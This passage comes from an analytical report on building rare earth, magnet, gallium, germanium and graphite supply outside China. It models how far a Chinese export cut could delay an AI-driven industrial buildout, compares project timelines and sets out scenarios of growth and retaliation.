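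Lynas has more to sell, but most of its output is already committed. S&P Global's *Govt policy, economic resilience drive growth of new mine-to-magnet supply chains* (2026) reports that the company will supply Japan with up to 7,200 tonnes of NdPr a year until 2038 and offer Japanese customers 75% of its heavy rare earth oxides. The Pentagon had promised Lynas $258 million for a heavy rare earth refinery in Texas, but Lynas said in 2025 that it might not build the plant. The United States has since arranged to buy about $96 million of Lynas's oxides over four years, which secures some material but does not add a refinery in the United States.

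Funding announcements need the same caution. The US Export-Import Bank has written letters of interest for up to $160 million to Pensana, which is building a mine in Angola, and up to $200 million to REalloys, which plans a North American supply chain from mine to magnet. These letters do not commit the bank to lend. By contrast, Serra Verde, a Brazilian mine rich in dysprosium and terbium, has secured $565 million from another US agency and plans to expand from 5,000 to 6,500 tonnes of oxide a year by the end of 2027.

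### Factories short of orders

In July 2026, Industrial Info Resources' *Slow Market for U.S. Rare-Earth Magnets Sends Players Abroad* described weak American demand for U.S.-made magnets, despite fears of a shortage. The firm was tracking more than $5.8 billion of active and proposed magnet projects in the country at the time.

Litinsky describes a very different market, in which demand exceeds 10X's planned capacity and the factory is fully contracted. But the Pentagon had guaranteed the sale of all of 10X's output before MP chose a site, so the full order book is weak evidence of demand from ordinary customers.

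The most likely reason for the weak orders is that American companies import many of their motors with the magnets already inside. After the truce, companies that buy magnets separately could again get large quantities from China, usually at lower prices. MP's finance chief expects customers to switch gradually as they use up existing supplies.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *America's manufacturing Achilles' heel*, compares this with American chip policy. The economist Soumaya Keynes told him that Washington had paid companies to build chip factories without making anyone buy the chips. The Pentagon's ban on Chinese magnets will create some demand for magnets made elsewhere from January 2027, but weapons use only a small share of all magnets, and carmakers could provide far more demand. Rare earths cost so little per car that requiring carmakers to buy some of their magnets outside China would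 cost drivers little. Without such a rule, each carmaker saves a few dollars by buying from China and leaves others to support American magnet factories.

### More ore than magnets

The IEA estimates that if all announced projects outside China went ahead, they and existing projects would by 2035 mine over 50,000 tonnes a year of the four magnet elements, refine less than 40,000 tonnes, and turn only about 18,000 tonnes into metal, alloys and magnets. The IEA's annual outlook puts refining at about two-thirds of mined supply and magnet making at one-third.

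Much of the new ore would still have to go to China. Pensana, for example, plans to produce 20,000 tonnes a year of mixed rare earth carbonate at its Angolan mine from early 2027, but another company will have to separate it. Mining has advanced faster than magnet production partly because miners can sell their product as a commodity, including to Chinese refiners, while magnet factories have to win customers one at a time.

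Rare earths make up 32% of a magnet's weight, so 18,000 tonnes of them would make about 56,000 tonnes of magnets, nearly four times what countries other than China make today. If all those magnets went to humanoid robots, they would supply 12 to 28 million robots a year. But the IEA expects demand for magnet rare earths outside China to grow by 50% by 2035 even at ordinary rates of growth. If countries outside China now use 40% of the world total, or about 36,000 tonnes, they would need 54,000 tonnes by then, and the planned magnet plants would meet a third of that demand. The IEA calculates that meeting all of it would require six times the magnet output expected from existing plants.

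The prospects for heavy rare earths look worse. Lichtenberg reports that the consulting firm McKinsey expects producers outside China to meet less than 20% of world demand for dysprosium and terbium in 2035, and says that other forecasters have similar estimates. World demand here includes China's. If China still used 60% of the total, 20% would be half of what the rest of the world needed. A government could keep many of its most important factories running by directing those supplies to them and getting them to use grain boundary diffusion.

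McKinsey may also be overestimating demand. It expects the world to use 176,000 tonnes of the magnet elements in 2035, three times as much as in 2022, while the IEA expects demand to pass 120,000 tonnes in 2030. The same refineries would cover a larger share of demand if it grew more slowly, and a smaller share if there were an industrial explosion.

China's share of rare earth refining has fallen since 2023, which is the most encouraging sign of progress. Of the main minerals the IEA follows, only rare earths saw refining become noticeably less concentrated, and the IEA credits government support. But the fall came from the United States and Malaysia, where MP and Lynas mostly refine light rare earths. MP did not separate dysprosium on a commercial scale in 2025. Its customers therefore depend less on China for neodymium, but motor factories that need heat-resistant magnets are about as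 exposed as before.

### From decision to qualified magnets

Before buying from a new magnet factory, a carmaker tests sample magnets for strength and resistance to corrosion and heat. It then builds them into motors, runs the motors for months and inspects the factory's production line. If the magnet maker changes its alloy or furnace settings, it may have to repeat some of the tests.

MP's first magnet factory is the best measure of how long the whole process takes. S&P Global dates the start of construction to April 2022, after a 2021 agreement with General Motors. The factory was selling alloy and other magnet ingredients by 2025 but needed until late 2026 to qualify its magnets. The table compares this timeline with those of other projects.

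| Project | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynas, dysprosium circuit in an existing refinery | Announced in mid-2024 | First oxide in May 2025 | Under a year |
| MP, heavy rare earth circuits in an existing refinery | Pentagon deal in July 2025 | Commercial scale due by the end of 2026 | Just under 1½ years |
| Neo, magnet factory in Estonia | Construction from mid-2023 | Opened in September 2025 | Just over 2 years, without the ramp-up |
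| MP, 10X magnet factory | Pentagon deal in July 2025 | Commissioning due in late 2028 | Almost 3½ years, without qualification |
| MP, first magnet factory | Construction from April 2022 | First qualified sales due in late 2026 | Over 4½ years |
| Iluka, new refinery | Decision in April 2022 | Commissioning due in 2027 | About 5 years |

A company that already runs a refinery can add a circuit for heavy rare earths much faster than a newcomer can build a plant. MP's time for this somewhat understates how long the work took, since the Pentagon first funded its heavy separation in 2022. A country under embargo would need heavy rare earth circuits most, provided it had suitable ore.

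Refineries also take time to reach stable operation. Michael Rosenthal, MP's operations chief, warned that even a minor disturbance in a separation circuit can have effects that last several weeks.

MP was also learning to make magnets while it built its first factory. It can reuse the alloys, furnace schedules and training at 10X, which helps explain why it expects to build that much larger plant in less time. More money and construction crews could shorten the schedule further. They would shorten qualification less, because a 3,000-hour motor endurance test takes about four months. A buyer could avoid that wait by agreeing to accept magnets before the test ends.

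## Building gallium, germanium and graphite supply outside China

Alumina refineries and zinc smelters outside China already process ore that contains gallium and germanium. Producing these metals therefore requires much less than producing dysprosium, for which a company needs suitable ore and a long row of separation tanks. Making battery graphite requires no scarce ore, but cell factories use enormous amounts of graphite and expect to pay only about $4 a kilogram.

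### Gallium from alumina refineries

Making a tonne of alumina takes roughly 2 to 2.5 tonnes of bauxite, which contains 100 to 125 grams of gallium at the average of 50 grams per tonne of ore. Some of the gallium leaves with the solid waste, and the recovery circuit captures only part of the rest. ATALCO, which runs the only alumina refinery in the United States, expects to make up to 50 tonnes of gallium a year alongside just over 1 million tonnes of alumina, according to Mathur (2026), in *ATALCO secures investment from US, Pinnacle affiliate to boost alumina, gallium output*. That is about 50 grams per tonne of alumina, or 40–50% of the gallium in the ore. The Greek company Metlen plans to produce the same amount of gallium alongside 1.265 million tonnes of alumina, or about 40 grams per tonne.

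For any refinery, then:

gallium (tonnes a year) = alumina (million tonnes a year) × gallium recovered (grams per tonne of alumina).

Refineries outside China make about 60 million tonnes of alumina a year. At 40 grams per tonne, they could recover 2,400 tonnes of gallium, more than two and a half times world output in 2025. A handful of refineries would be enough to meet demand, which is much lower. Schnebele puts American consumption at 19 tonnes, and Metlen says its 50 tonnes would cover current European demand.

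| Company and site | Metal | Planned output, tonnes a year | Main public support | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa and partners, Western Australia | Gallium | 100 | $174 million from the Pentagon; Australian and Japanese money | Construction began in August |
| ATALCO, Louisiana | Gallium | Up to 50 | $400 million from the Pentagon for the whole refinery | Pilot plant in testing in September |
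| Metlen, Greece | Gallium | 50 | €90 million EU loan for the whole expansion | Pilot output; full capacity due in 2028 |
| Korea Zinc, South Korea | Germanium | 14.2 | – | Plant about half built; high-purity metal due in early 2028 |
| Korea Zinc, Tennessee | Both, among 13 metals | – | $1.4 billion from the Pentagon, conditional | Some permits pending; first metals due in 2029 |

The largest gallium project is at Alcoa's Wagerup refinery in Western Australia. Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026) puts its capacity at about 10% of world demand. The Pentagon's stake is an estimated $174 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa’s alumina refinery*. Japan takes part through a joint venture between the trading house Sojitz and the state agency JOGMEC, according to its law firm, Clayton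 Utz (2026). In October 2025 Alcoa was aiming for an investment decision and first production in 2026. The decision came in July and excavation began in August, so production will almost certainly be late.

The Louisiana refinery dates from 1959, and much of its funding is meant to keep it producing alumina. Semiconductor Today's *ATALCO reaches $800m in funding for alumina refinery* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and private investors had each put in $400 million since January. The company expected a pilot plant to produce its first gallium that autumn. ElementUSA, which also has plans in Louisiana, wants to recover gallium from the red waste left by alumina refining and has a $29.9 million Pentagon award for a demonstration plant. Schnebele estimates that old plants in Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan, South Korea and Ukraine could still make about 100 tonnes a year in total, though some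 have been idle for a decade.

Price is less of an obstacle for gallium than for rare earths. Metlen claims a production cost below $300 a kilogram and hopes to reach $100, while gallium sells in Europe for more than $3,000, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). European prices are five times Chinese prices, which implies roughly $600 inside China, so Metlen could make money even there. It would struggle if China flooded the market. American importers paid an average of $277 a kilogram in 2021, slightly less than the $300 ceiling Metlen gives for its present costs.

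At $3,000 a kilogram, 50 grams of gallium adds $150 to the revenue from a tonne of alumina, which sells for a few hundred dollars. At $277 it adds $14, and most refiners would not bother to extract it. The new plants could bring the price down, since 200 tonnes a year is a lot of gallium for buyers outside China to absorb. European manufacturers have been reluctant to sign long contracts with Metlen, presumably because they fear paying more than competitors who buy from China. An unnamed American technology company has bought about a quarter of the planned output.

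Purification also limits supply, because these circuits yield only crude metal. According to the IEA, only one or two companies outside China supply the specialised equipment for ultra-pure refining and for making the compound chips. The United States has one company, in New York, that refines high-purity gallium.

The United States imports more gallium in wafers than as metal. In 2025 it imported about 110 tonnes of gallium arsenide wafers, which are 48% gallium by weight. They contained about 53 tonnes of gallium, about twice the 25 tonnes imported as metal. Louisiana could therefore produce more gallium than American factories buy as metal, and the country would still depend on foreign wafers. This dependence matters less if the wafers come from Japan or Germany, which both have established producers.

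### Germanium and the smelters that carry it

Germanium production outside China depends on zinc smelting, which is in much worse financial shape. A smelter buys concentrate for the value of the metal in it, minus a treatment fee that pays for the smelting. If the zinc is worth $1,200 and the fee is $200, the smelter pays the mine $1,000. If the fee is minus $20, it pays $1,220 for the same zinc and has to cover its power and wages from whatever else it can extract.

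Zinc and lead fees have turned negative, the IEA reports. Copper smelters, which recover other minor metals, agreed a benchmark fee of zero for 2026, and their spot fees have been negative since 2024. Fees have fallen because smelting capacity, above all in China, has grown faster than the supply of concentrate. China had around 15% of copper smelting capacity in 2005 and has accounted for over 90% of the growth since. *Zinc* (Tolcin, 2026) attributes most of the small rise in world refined zinc output in 2025 to new Chinese plants. If smelters outside China close, they will stop producing germanium too, even if its price is high.

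Low fees also give smelters a reason to start recovering germanium. The metal cost $6,125 a kilogram on 2 December 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier, according to *최윤범의 게르마늄 투자…가격은 1년 새 두 배, 투자비는 7분의 1* (장, 2026). Korea Zinc plans to make 14.2 tonnes of high-purity germanium a year at its Onsan refinery in South Korea, which produced 610,000 tonnes of zinc in 2025. That is only 23 grams per tonne of zinc, but it would bring in $143 at the December price.

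The Onsan germanium plant is cheap because nearly all the surrounding facilities already exist. *How Korea Zinc's Onsan refinery is powering US critical minerals ambitions* (Lee, 2026) describes how the company feeds residues from each metal into the refining of the others. By converting part of a subsidiary's nickel refinery, Korea Zinc cut the cost of the germanium project from 140 billion won to 20 billion won (about $15 million). The company started making a semi-refined product in late 2026 and plans to sell 14.5 tonnes of it in 2027, and high-purity metal in the first half of 2028. Its sales forecast of 250 billion won a year looks optimistic because it implies a price about twice the current one.

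China exported 36.7 tonnes of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023 and 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025, according to Tolcin. The drop is equivalent to 39 tonnes a year, and Onsan's 14 tonnes would replace a little over a third of it.

Korea Zinc plans a much larger project in Clarksville, Tennessee, a $7.4 billion smelter for zinc, lead, copper and ten other metals, including gallium and germanium. Korea Zinc (2025) expects full construction to start in 2027 and the three base metals to come first, in 2029, so germanium will probably take longer. *Korea Zinc’s $7.4b smelter gains importance amid US-China rivalry* (Ahn, 2026) reports that the project passed its environmental assessment in September 2026 and won approval for its electricity supply in November, but still needs other permits. Two large shareholders fighting for control of the company first opposed the financing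 but later accepted it.

The site has an unusual advantage in its waste. S&P Global reports that five ponds there hold about 620,000 tonnes of old smelting residue, which Korea Zinc intends to rework for germanium, gallium and indium. The deal also includes two local zinc mines, which their owner suspended in November 2023. Before then, the existing Clarksville smelter extracted a germanium concentrate and exported it for others to refine. Similarly, the United States mined 670,000 tonnes of zinc in 2025 and exported 630,000 tonnes in concentrate.

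Part of that goes from the Red Dog mine in Alaska to the Canadian company Teck's plant at Trail, British Columbia, which recovers germanium as dioxide and tetrachloride. American imports of the dioxide, much of it Canadian, rose 55% in 2025, though buyers may have been hurrying to beat possible tariffs. Red Dog's ore is getting poorer as the mine nears the end of its life, so the Trail plant will need another source.

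The Belgian refiner Umicore has found a source of germanium that doesn't depend on zinc smelters. In 2024 it agreed to take germanium from a slag heap in Lubumbashi, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where a subsidiary of the state mining company Gécamines processes the waste of an old smelter. Gécamines has said that the site could eventually supply up to 30% of the world's germanium, which would make it far more important than the Onsan smelter. That figure is the owner's hope, and reaching it depends on a plant in a country with unreliable power and transport. But Umicore's refinery is already established, and Belgium supplied 41% of American germanium imports from 2021 to 2024, compared with China's 23%.

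### Graphite at four dollars a kilogram

In *America can’t afford to give up on graphite*, Horadam (2026), who worked on the problem as a policymaker, calls graphite one of the weakest points in American energy supply chains. The chemistry is old, and synthetic graphite is made from coke. But a new producer must match Chinese prices on an industrial scale, using equipment that only a few companies outside China make.

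American importers paid $347 million for 84,000 tonnes of Chinese graphite in 2023, or $4.12 a kilogram, according to the International Trade Administration. Furnaces that turn coke into graphite use roughly 10 megawatt-hours per tonne. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $800 a tonne, about a fifth of the selling price, before the producer has paid for coke, labour or the furnace. A plant making 100,000 tonnes a year would draw about 114 megawatts around the clock and compete for power with data centres that can pay far more. Natural graphite does not need these furnaces, and Westwater Resources argues that it is cheaper, though the company has an interest in saying so because it is developing a plant in Alabama. IISD finds that anode makers increasingly prefer synthetic graphite.

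North American producers of battery anode material asked Washington for protection from Chinese imports in December 2024. The Commerce Department set duties of up to 169.5% for most Chinese exporters, according to pv magazine's *US says China not undercutting domestic battery anode makers* (2026). The duties never took effect because the US International Trade Commission voted 2–1 on 12 March 2026 that Chinese anode material does not injure American industry (USITC, 2026), a finding that rules out duties. Tesla had lobbied against them, arguing that American producers could not yet meet carmakers' needs in quality or scale (Caixin Global, 2026). Washington had separately announced a 25% tariff on natural graphite for 2026.

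The full duty would have added about $7 to the cost of a kilowatt-hour of storage. For a one-gigawatt data centre with a four-hour battery, that is $28 million, which the developer could easily afford. The duty would have been a much bigger burden on companies selling cheap electric cars.

A tariff would not have solved the qualification problem either. Graphite reacts with the liquid in a battery cell each time the cell charges, and small differences in the graphite's surface can shorten the battery's life. Cell makers therefore qualify graphite by charging and discharging test cells for months. At six full cycles a day, 1,000 cycles take five and a half months.

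In 2021 Tesla agreed to buy graphite from a plant in Vidalia, Louisiana, owned by the Australian company Syrah Resources. The plant began production in early 2024 and can make 11,250 tonnes a year, enough for fewer than three of those data centre batteries. In 2025 Tesla claimed that Syrah had failed to deliver acceptable samples and threatened to end the contract. It did not withdraw the threat until June 2026, according to *Tesla's Graphite Gamble* (Francis, 2026). Syrah has also cut output at its mine in Mozambique because of weak demand and expensive diesel, according to Argus Media's *Australia's Syrah cuts Mozambique graphite output in 2Q* (2026), and Mozambique has introduced graphite trade restrictions of its own.

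Other North American projects are no further along. Novonix is developing synthetic graphite production in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and Nouveau Monde plans a mine and an anode plant in Quebec, where hydroelectric power is cheap. Westwater has a line in Alabama that makes samples for customers to test.

Chinese companies are expanding abroad faster. Indonesia supplied 31% of American anode imports in the first eight months of 2025, according to Stewart, and a Chinese company had recently opened a graphite plant there. Indonesia also received a third of China's exports of purified spherical graphite, so a Chinese embargo could also stop some of Indonesia's anode exports to the United States.

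### Which dependence could end first

Gallium supply could come first, perhaps within two years of a serious decision to build it. Refineries already process ore that contains gallium, and a few recovery circuits would be enough. ATALCO was testing a pilot plant about eight months after its first public funding. A country that insisted on making everything at home would need longer to add ultra-pure refining and wafer production.

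Building germanium supply outside China would probably take three to five years. The amounts are tiny, but they depend on a few smelters, slag heaps and ageing mines, and the United States would have to rely on Korean, Canadian and Belgian refiners until at least 2029. Governments might also have to subsidise zinc smelting to keep germanium production going. Graphite would take the longest, probably until well into the 2030s at the present pace, because it needs dozens of plants the size of Syrah's and buyers willing to qualify each one.

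Rapid growth could change that order. If every zinc smelter matched Onsan's 23 grams of germanium per tonne of zinc, the 13.8 million tonnes of zinc refined in 2025 would yield only about 320 tonnes of germanium. Graphite is not a by-product, so its supply has no such limit. A country with plenty of electricity and robots to build furnaces could keep doubling its graphite output for years, provided its battery makers accepted the product.

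## How far a supply cut would delay a fast industrial buildout

Replacing Chinese supply would take about a year by adding a heavy rare earth circuit to a working refinery, and up to five years by building a new plant. At today's rate of growth, a country whose industry stopped growing for a year would hardly fall behind its rival. If industry doubled every 14 months, a one-year pause would leave the country with little more than half of its rival's output.

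### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose that two countries have equal output and grow at the same rate, until one of them stops growing for a time d. When it starts again, its rival is larger by a factor of

2^(d ÷ T),

where T is the doubling time. The table gives the rival's lead. Thirty years is close to today's pace. Four years is how long Binder expects energy output to take to double after full automation, and 1.2 years is his doubling time for a mature automated economy.

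| Length of the stop | Lead if T = 30 years | Lead if T = 4 years | Lead if T = 1.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.6% | 4% | 16% |
| 6 months | 1% | 9% | 33% |
| 1 year | 2% | 19% | 78% |
| 2 years | 5% | 41% | 217% |

Binder relies on the same arithmetic. If output doubles every year, a country that starts two years before its rival produces four times as much.

The formula assumes that the cut stops all growth, does the rival no harm and leaves a permanent gap. These assumptions mostly exaggerate the damage.

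A magnet cut might stop robot production but little else. Robot making is only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy that *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes. A country that built no robots for a year could still add power stations, steel mills and data centres, and its existing robots would keep working. At first, people could staff the new plants. Binder points out that if machines can do 19 tasks in 20, the workers they free can do the remaining one, so production can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. Similarly, office workers whom AI had replaced could take factory jobs while robots were scarce. Forethought expects AI to direct human labour in the earliest stage of an industrial explosion anyway.

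As robots took over more of the work, people could replace a smaller share of it. A robot working around the clock puts in 8,760 hours a year, against about 2,000 for a person. One million robots work as many hours as 4.4 million people, and 20 million work as many as 88 million. The United States might find four million spare workers for its factories, but not 88 million, which is about half its workforce.

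If half of all growth depended on new robots, a one-year halt in making them would set the country back by six months of growth, giving its rival a 33% lead at the fastest doubling time. The country could make up some of the lost growth. Robot makers could keep producing frames and gears during the cut and fit the motors later. Doubling robot production for a year afterwards would take only another 1.4% of output.

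A country could also build robots with worse motors. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests what happens if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as expected. In Binder's table, growth with every plant running around the clock falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year. That is a drop of more than 40%, although he later wrote that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. After a year, an unaffected rival would be 39% ahead, the same lead it would gain if the country stopped growing for five months. Weaker magnets would raise the cost of robots far less than tenfold. Even if they doubled the cost of both robots and computing, the country would lose two to four weeks of growth a year, by a rough interpolation from Binder's figures. It would lose more while engineers redesigned the joints and the robot factories stood idle.

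Retaliation would narrow the gap, because the gap depends on the difference between the two sides' delays. If the United States lost a year and China lost three months because it couldn't get foreign chips and software, China's lead at the fastest doubling time would be 54%.

The delayed country could also catch up by consuming less. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months, so a one-year halt in growth would put an equal rival 52% ahead. If the delayed country then reinvested three-quarters of its output, it would double about every 13 months and draw level in two years. But if economies speed up as they grow, the gap in output would widen even after supply returns, because the delayed country would stay a year behind on the same path. Once the doubling time fell to six months, it would produce a quarter of its rival's output.

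### Before, during or after the transition

In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders once AI and robots can do all the work. Output of machinery and metals grows quickly because fast growth needs far more of them than today's economy makes. Electricity output grows more slowly because the industry is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. It doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years.

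In the model, energy output doubles in 2.4 years if all new capital starts work as soon as it is paid for, in 4.1 years if it starts six months later, and in 5.6 years if it starts a year later. If a lasting shortage of motors delayed every new machine by an extra six months, the first doubling would come about a year and a half later.

A supply cut would do the least damage before the transition. At a 30-year doubling time, each month without growth puts the rival only 0.2% ahead. The world's stock of robots took six years for its latest doubling, according to Forethought, so a cut would prevent little robot growth. An early cut would matter much more if it delayed the AI that starts the transition, because every later doubling would then come late too. But data centres need few of these materials, so probably only a long shortage of yttrium or germanium could cause that delay.

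During the transition, demand for magnets would exceed supply. Building ten million humanoid robots a year would require more magnets than all countries other than China now make. A fixed reserve that covered six months of demand at the start would cover only weeks three years later. If a government ordered a refinery in the first year, the refinery might open in the third or fifth, near the end of the transition. The government would also have to compete with every other investor for builders and equipment. A refinery begun before the transition would cost less and open when the country needed it.

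Each lost month does the most damage after the transition, when it puts the rival 5% ahead. But by then the country would have enormous machinery and construction industries and could build refineries easily, though it might not have built them if Chinese magnets had stayed cheap and plentiful. The worst time for a cut is therefore probably late in the transition, when robots do much of the work and growth has sped up, but the new refineries have not opened.

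### Whether AI would shorten the wait

Ball, in Hyperdimensional, hopes that AI will design better extractants, that automated laboratories will test them, and that reinforcement learning will improve the extraction itself. An extractant with a separation factor of 1.55 needs at least 32 ideal stages to split neodymium from praseodymium to 99.9% purity. One with a factor of 3 would need only 13, so the refinery could be much smaller. In September 2026, USA Rare Earth, the quantum computing company Pasqal and the AI firm Raven Systems announced a project to find better extractants (Arnoldi, 2026, *USA Rare Earth announces AI, quantum computing partnership for optimised processing*). They have yet to report one.

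Automated laboratories have already made similar searches faster. *The convergent laboratory* (2026), a review of AI in chemistry, describes seven that Sargent and colleagues have built, including one for scaling up production. In one demonstration, they tested 30 catalysts in two hours. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of materials discovery, reports that AI made the search for good reaction conditions ten times faster, but finds that automated laboratories are still hard to scale up. These results concern catalysts and other reactions. An extractant for rare earths must also survive long use in strong acid, which takes more than two hours to test.

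The best example of AI in an actual separation plant is in Canada. The Saskatchewan Research Council, a public research organisation, began its project in 2020 and planned to buy separation cells abroad until China restricted their export. Its engineers then designed their own and welded more than 400 of them from PVC, according to the council's *Innovation by Design* (2023). They also wrote a control system that uses AI to detect imbalances and keep the cells steady with little help from operators. By comparison, a typical Chinese plant employs hundreds of workers, Mining Metal News reports in *Canada launches AI plant to challenge China's rare earth grip*.

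The Saskatchewan Research Council once expected the plant to be fully operational in late 2024. It was still in early commissioning in 2026, and full operation is now due in 2027, seven years after the project started. The control system may make the plant cheaper to run, but engineers still had to design, build and test the equipment. More capable AI could presumably have designed the cells much sooner.

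In November 2026, Aclara, a company developing heavy rare earth supply in the Americas, finished the first phase of a "digital twin" with Argonne National Laboratory, according to Aclara Resources' *Aclara and Argonne National Laboratory Complete the First Phase* (2026). Engineers could use this computer model of a heavy rare earth separation process to simulate faults before they fill any tanks. Aclara is still building small plants before large ones. In October, it launched a demonstration plant for metals and alloys in Chile with its partner CAP, according to Mishra's *Aclara, CAP launch rare earth metals demonstration plant in Chile* (2026).

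The next table gives rough estimates, based on recent projects, of how much time AI could save on a new refinery and magnet factory. The estimates assume that AI does nearly all the engineering, while people still do most of the building.

| Step | Recent pace | With AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process research | 6 months | 1 month | Tests on the actual ore |
| Pilot runs | 6 months | 4 months | Circuits need weeks to settle after a change |
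| Design and permits | 9 months | 2 months | Official approval |
| Equipment and construction | 18 months | 10 months | Suppliers' queues for furnaces, presses and casters |
| Start-up | 9 months | 6 months | Reaching steady output |
| Customer qualification | 6 months | 5 months | Endurance tests |
| Total | 54 months | 28 months | |

AI would cut the total time by about half. Even if it did the research, design and permits instantly, it would save only another three months, because most of the remaining time is spent on physical work. In an emergency, a government could save more time by ordering equipment before the pilot runs end and accepting magnets before customers finish testing them, but it would risk paying for a plant that does not work.

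The same AI would increase demand. At 5% growth a year, magnet demand rises by a quarter in 54 months. If demand doubled every year, it would grow fivefold in 28 months. A factory sized for demand on the day of the order would then open with a fifth of the capacity the country needed. The government would have to pay for five times as much capacity in advance. It could afford to, but would do so only if it believed the boom was coming.

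Demand would grow in China too, which the geopolitics newsletter Red Line considers a bigger threat to American supply than export controls. In its high-risk scenario, Chinese demand for rare earths grows by 10–12% a year and exports shrink without any embargo. Chinese factories make 94% of the world's sintered magnets. If Chinese buyers use 60% of the world total, about a third of the factories' output is left for export. If Chinese demand grew by 12% a year and output by 5%, this surplus would disappear in seven years. If demand doubled every year and output grew by half, it would disappear in 19 months. A country that had planned only for an embargo could then run short even if China's policy didn't change.

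### When China would have reason to cut

China's leverage will shrink as refineries and magnet plants open elsewhere, so Beijing has a reason to use it early. Rhodium Group describes China trying to make its own high-tech inputs while the United States and its allies try to replace Chinese minerals. A decisive advance by either side would leave the other with fewer options.

However, a cut does more damage when growth is faster, which gives China a reason to wait. Suppose a cut in 2027 could stop American growth for a year, but new plants reduced this to three months by 2031. With a doubling time of 30 years in 2027, the year-long stop would give China a 2% lead. If the doubling time fell to 1.2 years by 2031, even a three-month stop would give it a 16% lead. An early cut would also push other countries to build new plants faster. In a scenario where the allies work together, Rhodium Group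 expects extreme retaliation only to speed up the diversification that Beijing fears.

Waiting to cut supply is also risky for Beijing, because it cannot know when a takeoff will begin or how well prepared its rivals will be. It would be most tempted to act if the United States automated first. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether a state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. At the fastest doubling time, a one-year head start would give the United States a 78% lead, and stopping American growth for a year would cancel it.

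A supply cut meant to hold back a rival for good looks the same in its first months as one meant to win concessions, so firms in the target country might wait for a deal and lose the time they needed to redesign their motors. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thinks China probably intended its October 2025 controls to gain bargaining leverage, retaliate, weaken American and allied technology, and perhaps secure a lasting hold on manufacturing.

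China would lose imports and customers too. The American and Chinese economies are deeply linked, unlike the American and Soviet economies during the Cold War (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Rhodium Group argues that China depends on exports because its home market cannot absorb everything its factories make. This dependence would restrain China less in an industrial explosion, because an automated economy can put its output into new factories instead of selling it abroad. China would still need foreign chips until it could make enough of its own.

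The gravest risk for Beijing is war. The security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch called China's October 2025 licensing rules, which it soon suspended, "an economic equivalent of nuclear war", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *How China Plans to Destroy the U.S. AI Industry*. A complete cut in the middle of a takeoff would be far more threatening. Matthews argues that long restrictions would also damage the defence industry on which American deterrence rests. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might fight while its stocks lasted, as Japan did in December 1941, a few months after the United States cut off its oil.

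Taiwan is the most likely place for such a conflict. Rhodium Group already considers the risk of serious coercion there elevated during Trump's presidency. Fighting around Taiwan could also stop production of the advanced chips that both countries' AI depends on. If it did, a mineral cut that led to the fighting would slow China as well.

### Three scenarios

A fuller version of the delay formula allows for stocks, partial stoppages and retaliation. The rival ends up larger by a factor of

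2^([s × (m − k) − r] ÷ T).

Here m is the number of months until supply returns, k the number of months the stock lasts, s the share of growth that stops once the stock runs out, r the months of growth that the rival loses to retaliation, and T the doubling time in months. The table applies the formula to an American economy that starts level with China's. All the inputs are assumptions.

| | Prepared economy | Cut during the transition | Unprepared automated economy |
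|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time (T) | 14.4 months | 48 months | 14.4 months |
| Time until supply returns (m) | 12 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Stocks (k) | 6 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| Share of growth that stops (s) | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| China's loss from retaliation (r) | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Result | China 7% behind | China 12% ahead | China about twice as large |

A prepared economy would have built heavy rare earth circuits and magnet factories before it needed them, and expanded them and its reserves as it grew. Its own plants would meet most of its demand, so the cut would set its growth back by six weeks and China's by three months. Private companies are unlikely to do this unprompted while Chinese magnets are cheaper. It might take the measures in Rhodium Group's favourable scenario for 2035, in which the United States and its allies pool their demand,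 set tariffs on Chinese goods high enough to make other suppliers competitive, and agree on a further tariff that takes effect automatically if China withholds critical inputs.

A cut during the transition is more likely to succeed if capable AI and robots arrive within the next few years. Most of the planned heavy rare earth and magnet capacity would not yet be running, and the United States would be trying to build millions of robots with magnets from China. The 12% estimate assumes that the government gives scarce magnets to the most useful machines and that people do much of the work robots would have done. If the government failed to ration magnets and three-quarters of growth stopped, China's lead would be 22%. American robot production would fall further behind than total output, and the shortage of robots would do more harm with each later doubling.

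The unprepared automated economy would have relied on Chinese magnets throughout the transition. That would require China to sell them cheaply for years and then cut them off, and American officials to leave the gap open the whole time. This starts to happen in Rhodium Group's unfavourable scenario, where Washington lowers tariffs on China as part of a bargain, companies lose their reason to move production, and dependence on Chinese minerals deepens. Still, an economy building thousands of factories seems unlikely to neglect a few refineries, and if it had the ore, it would not need two years to build them. If robot crews restored supply in nine months, China would end up 16% larger instead of twice as large.
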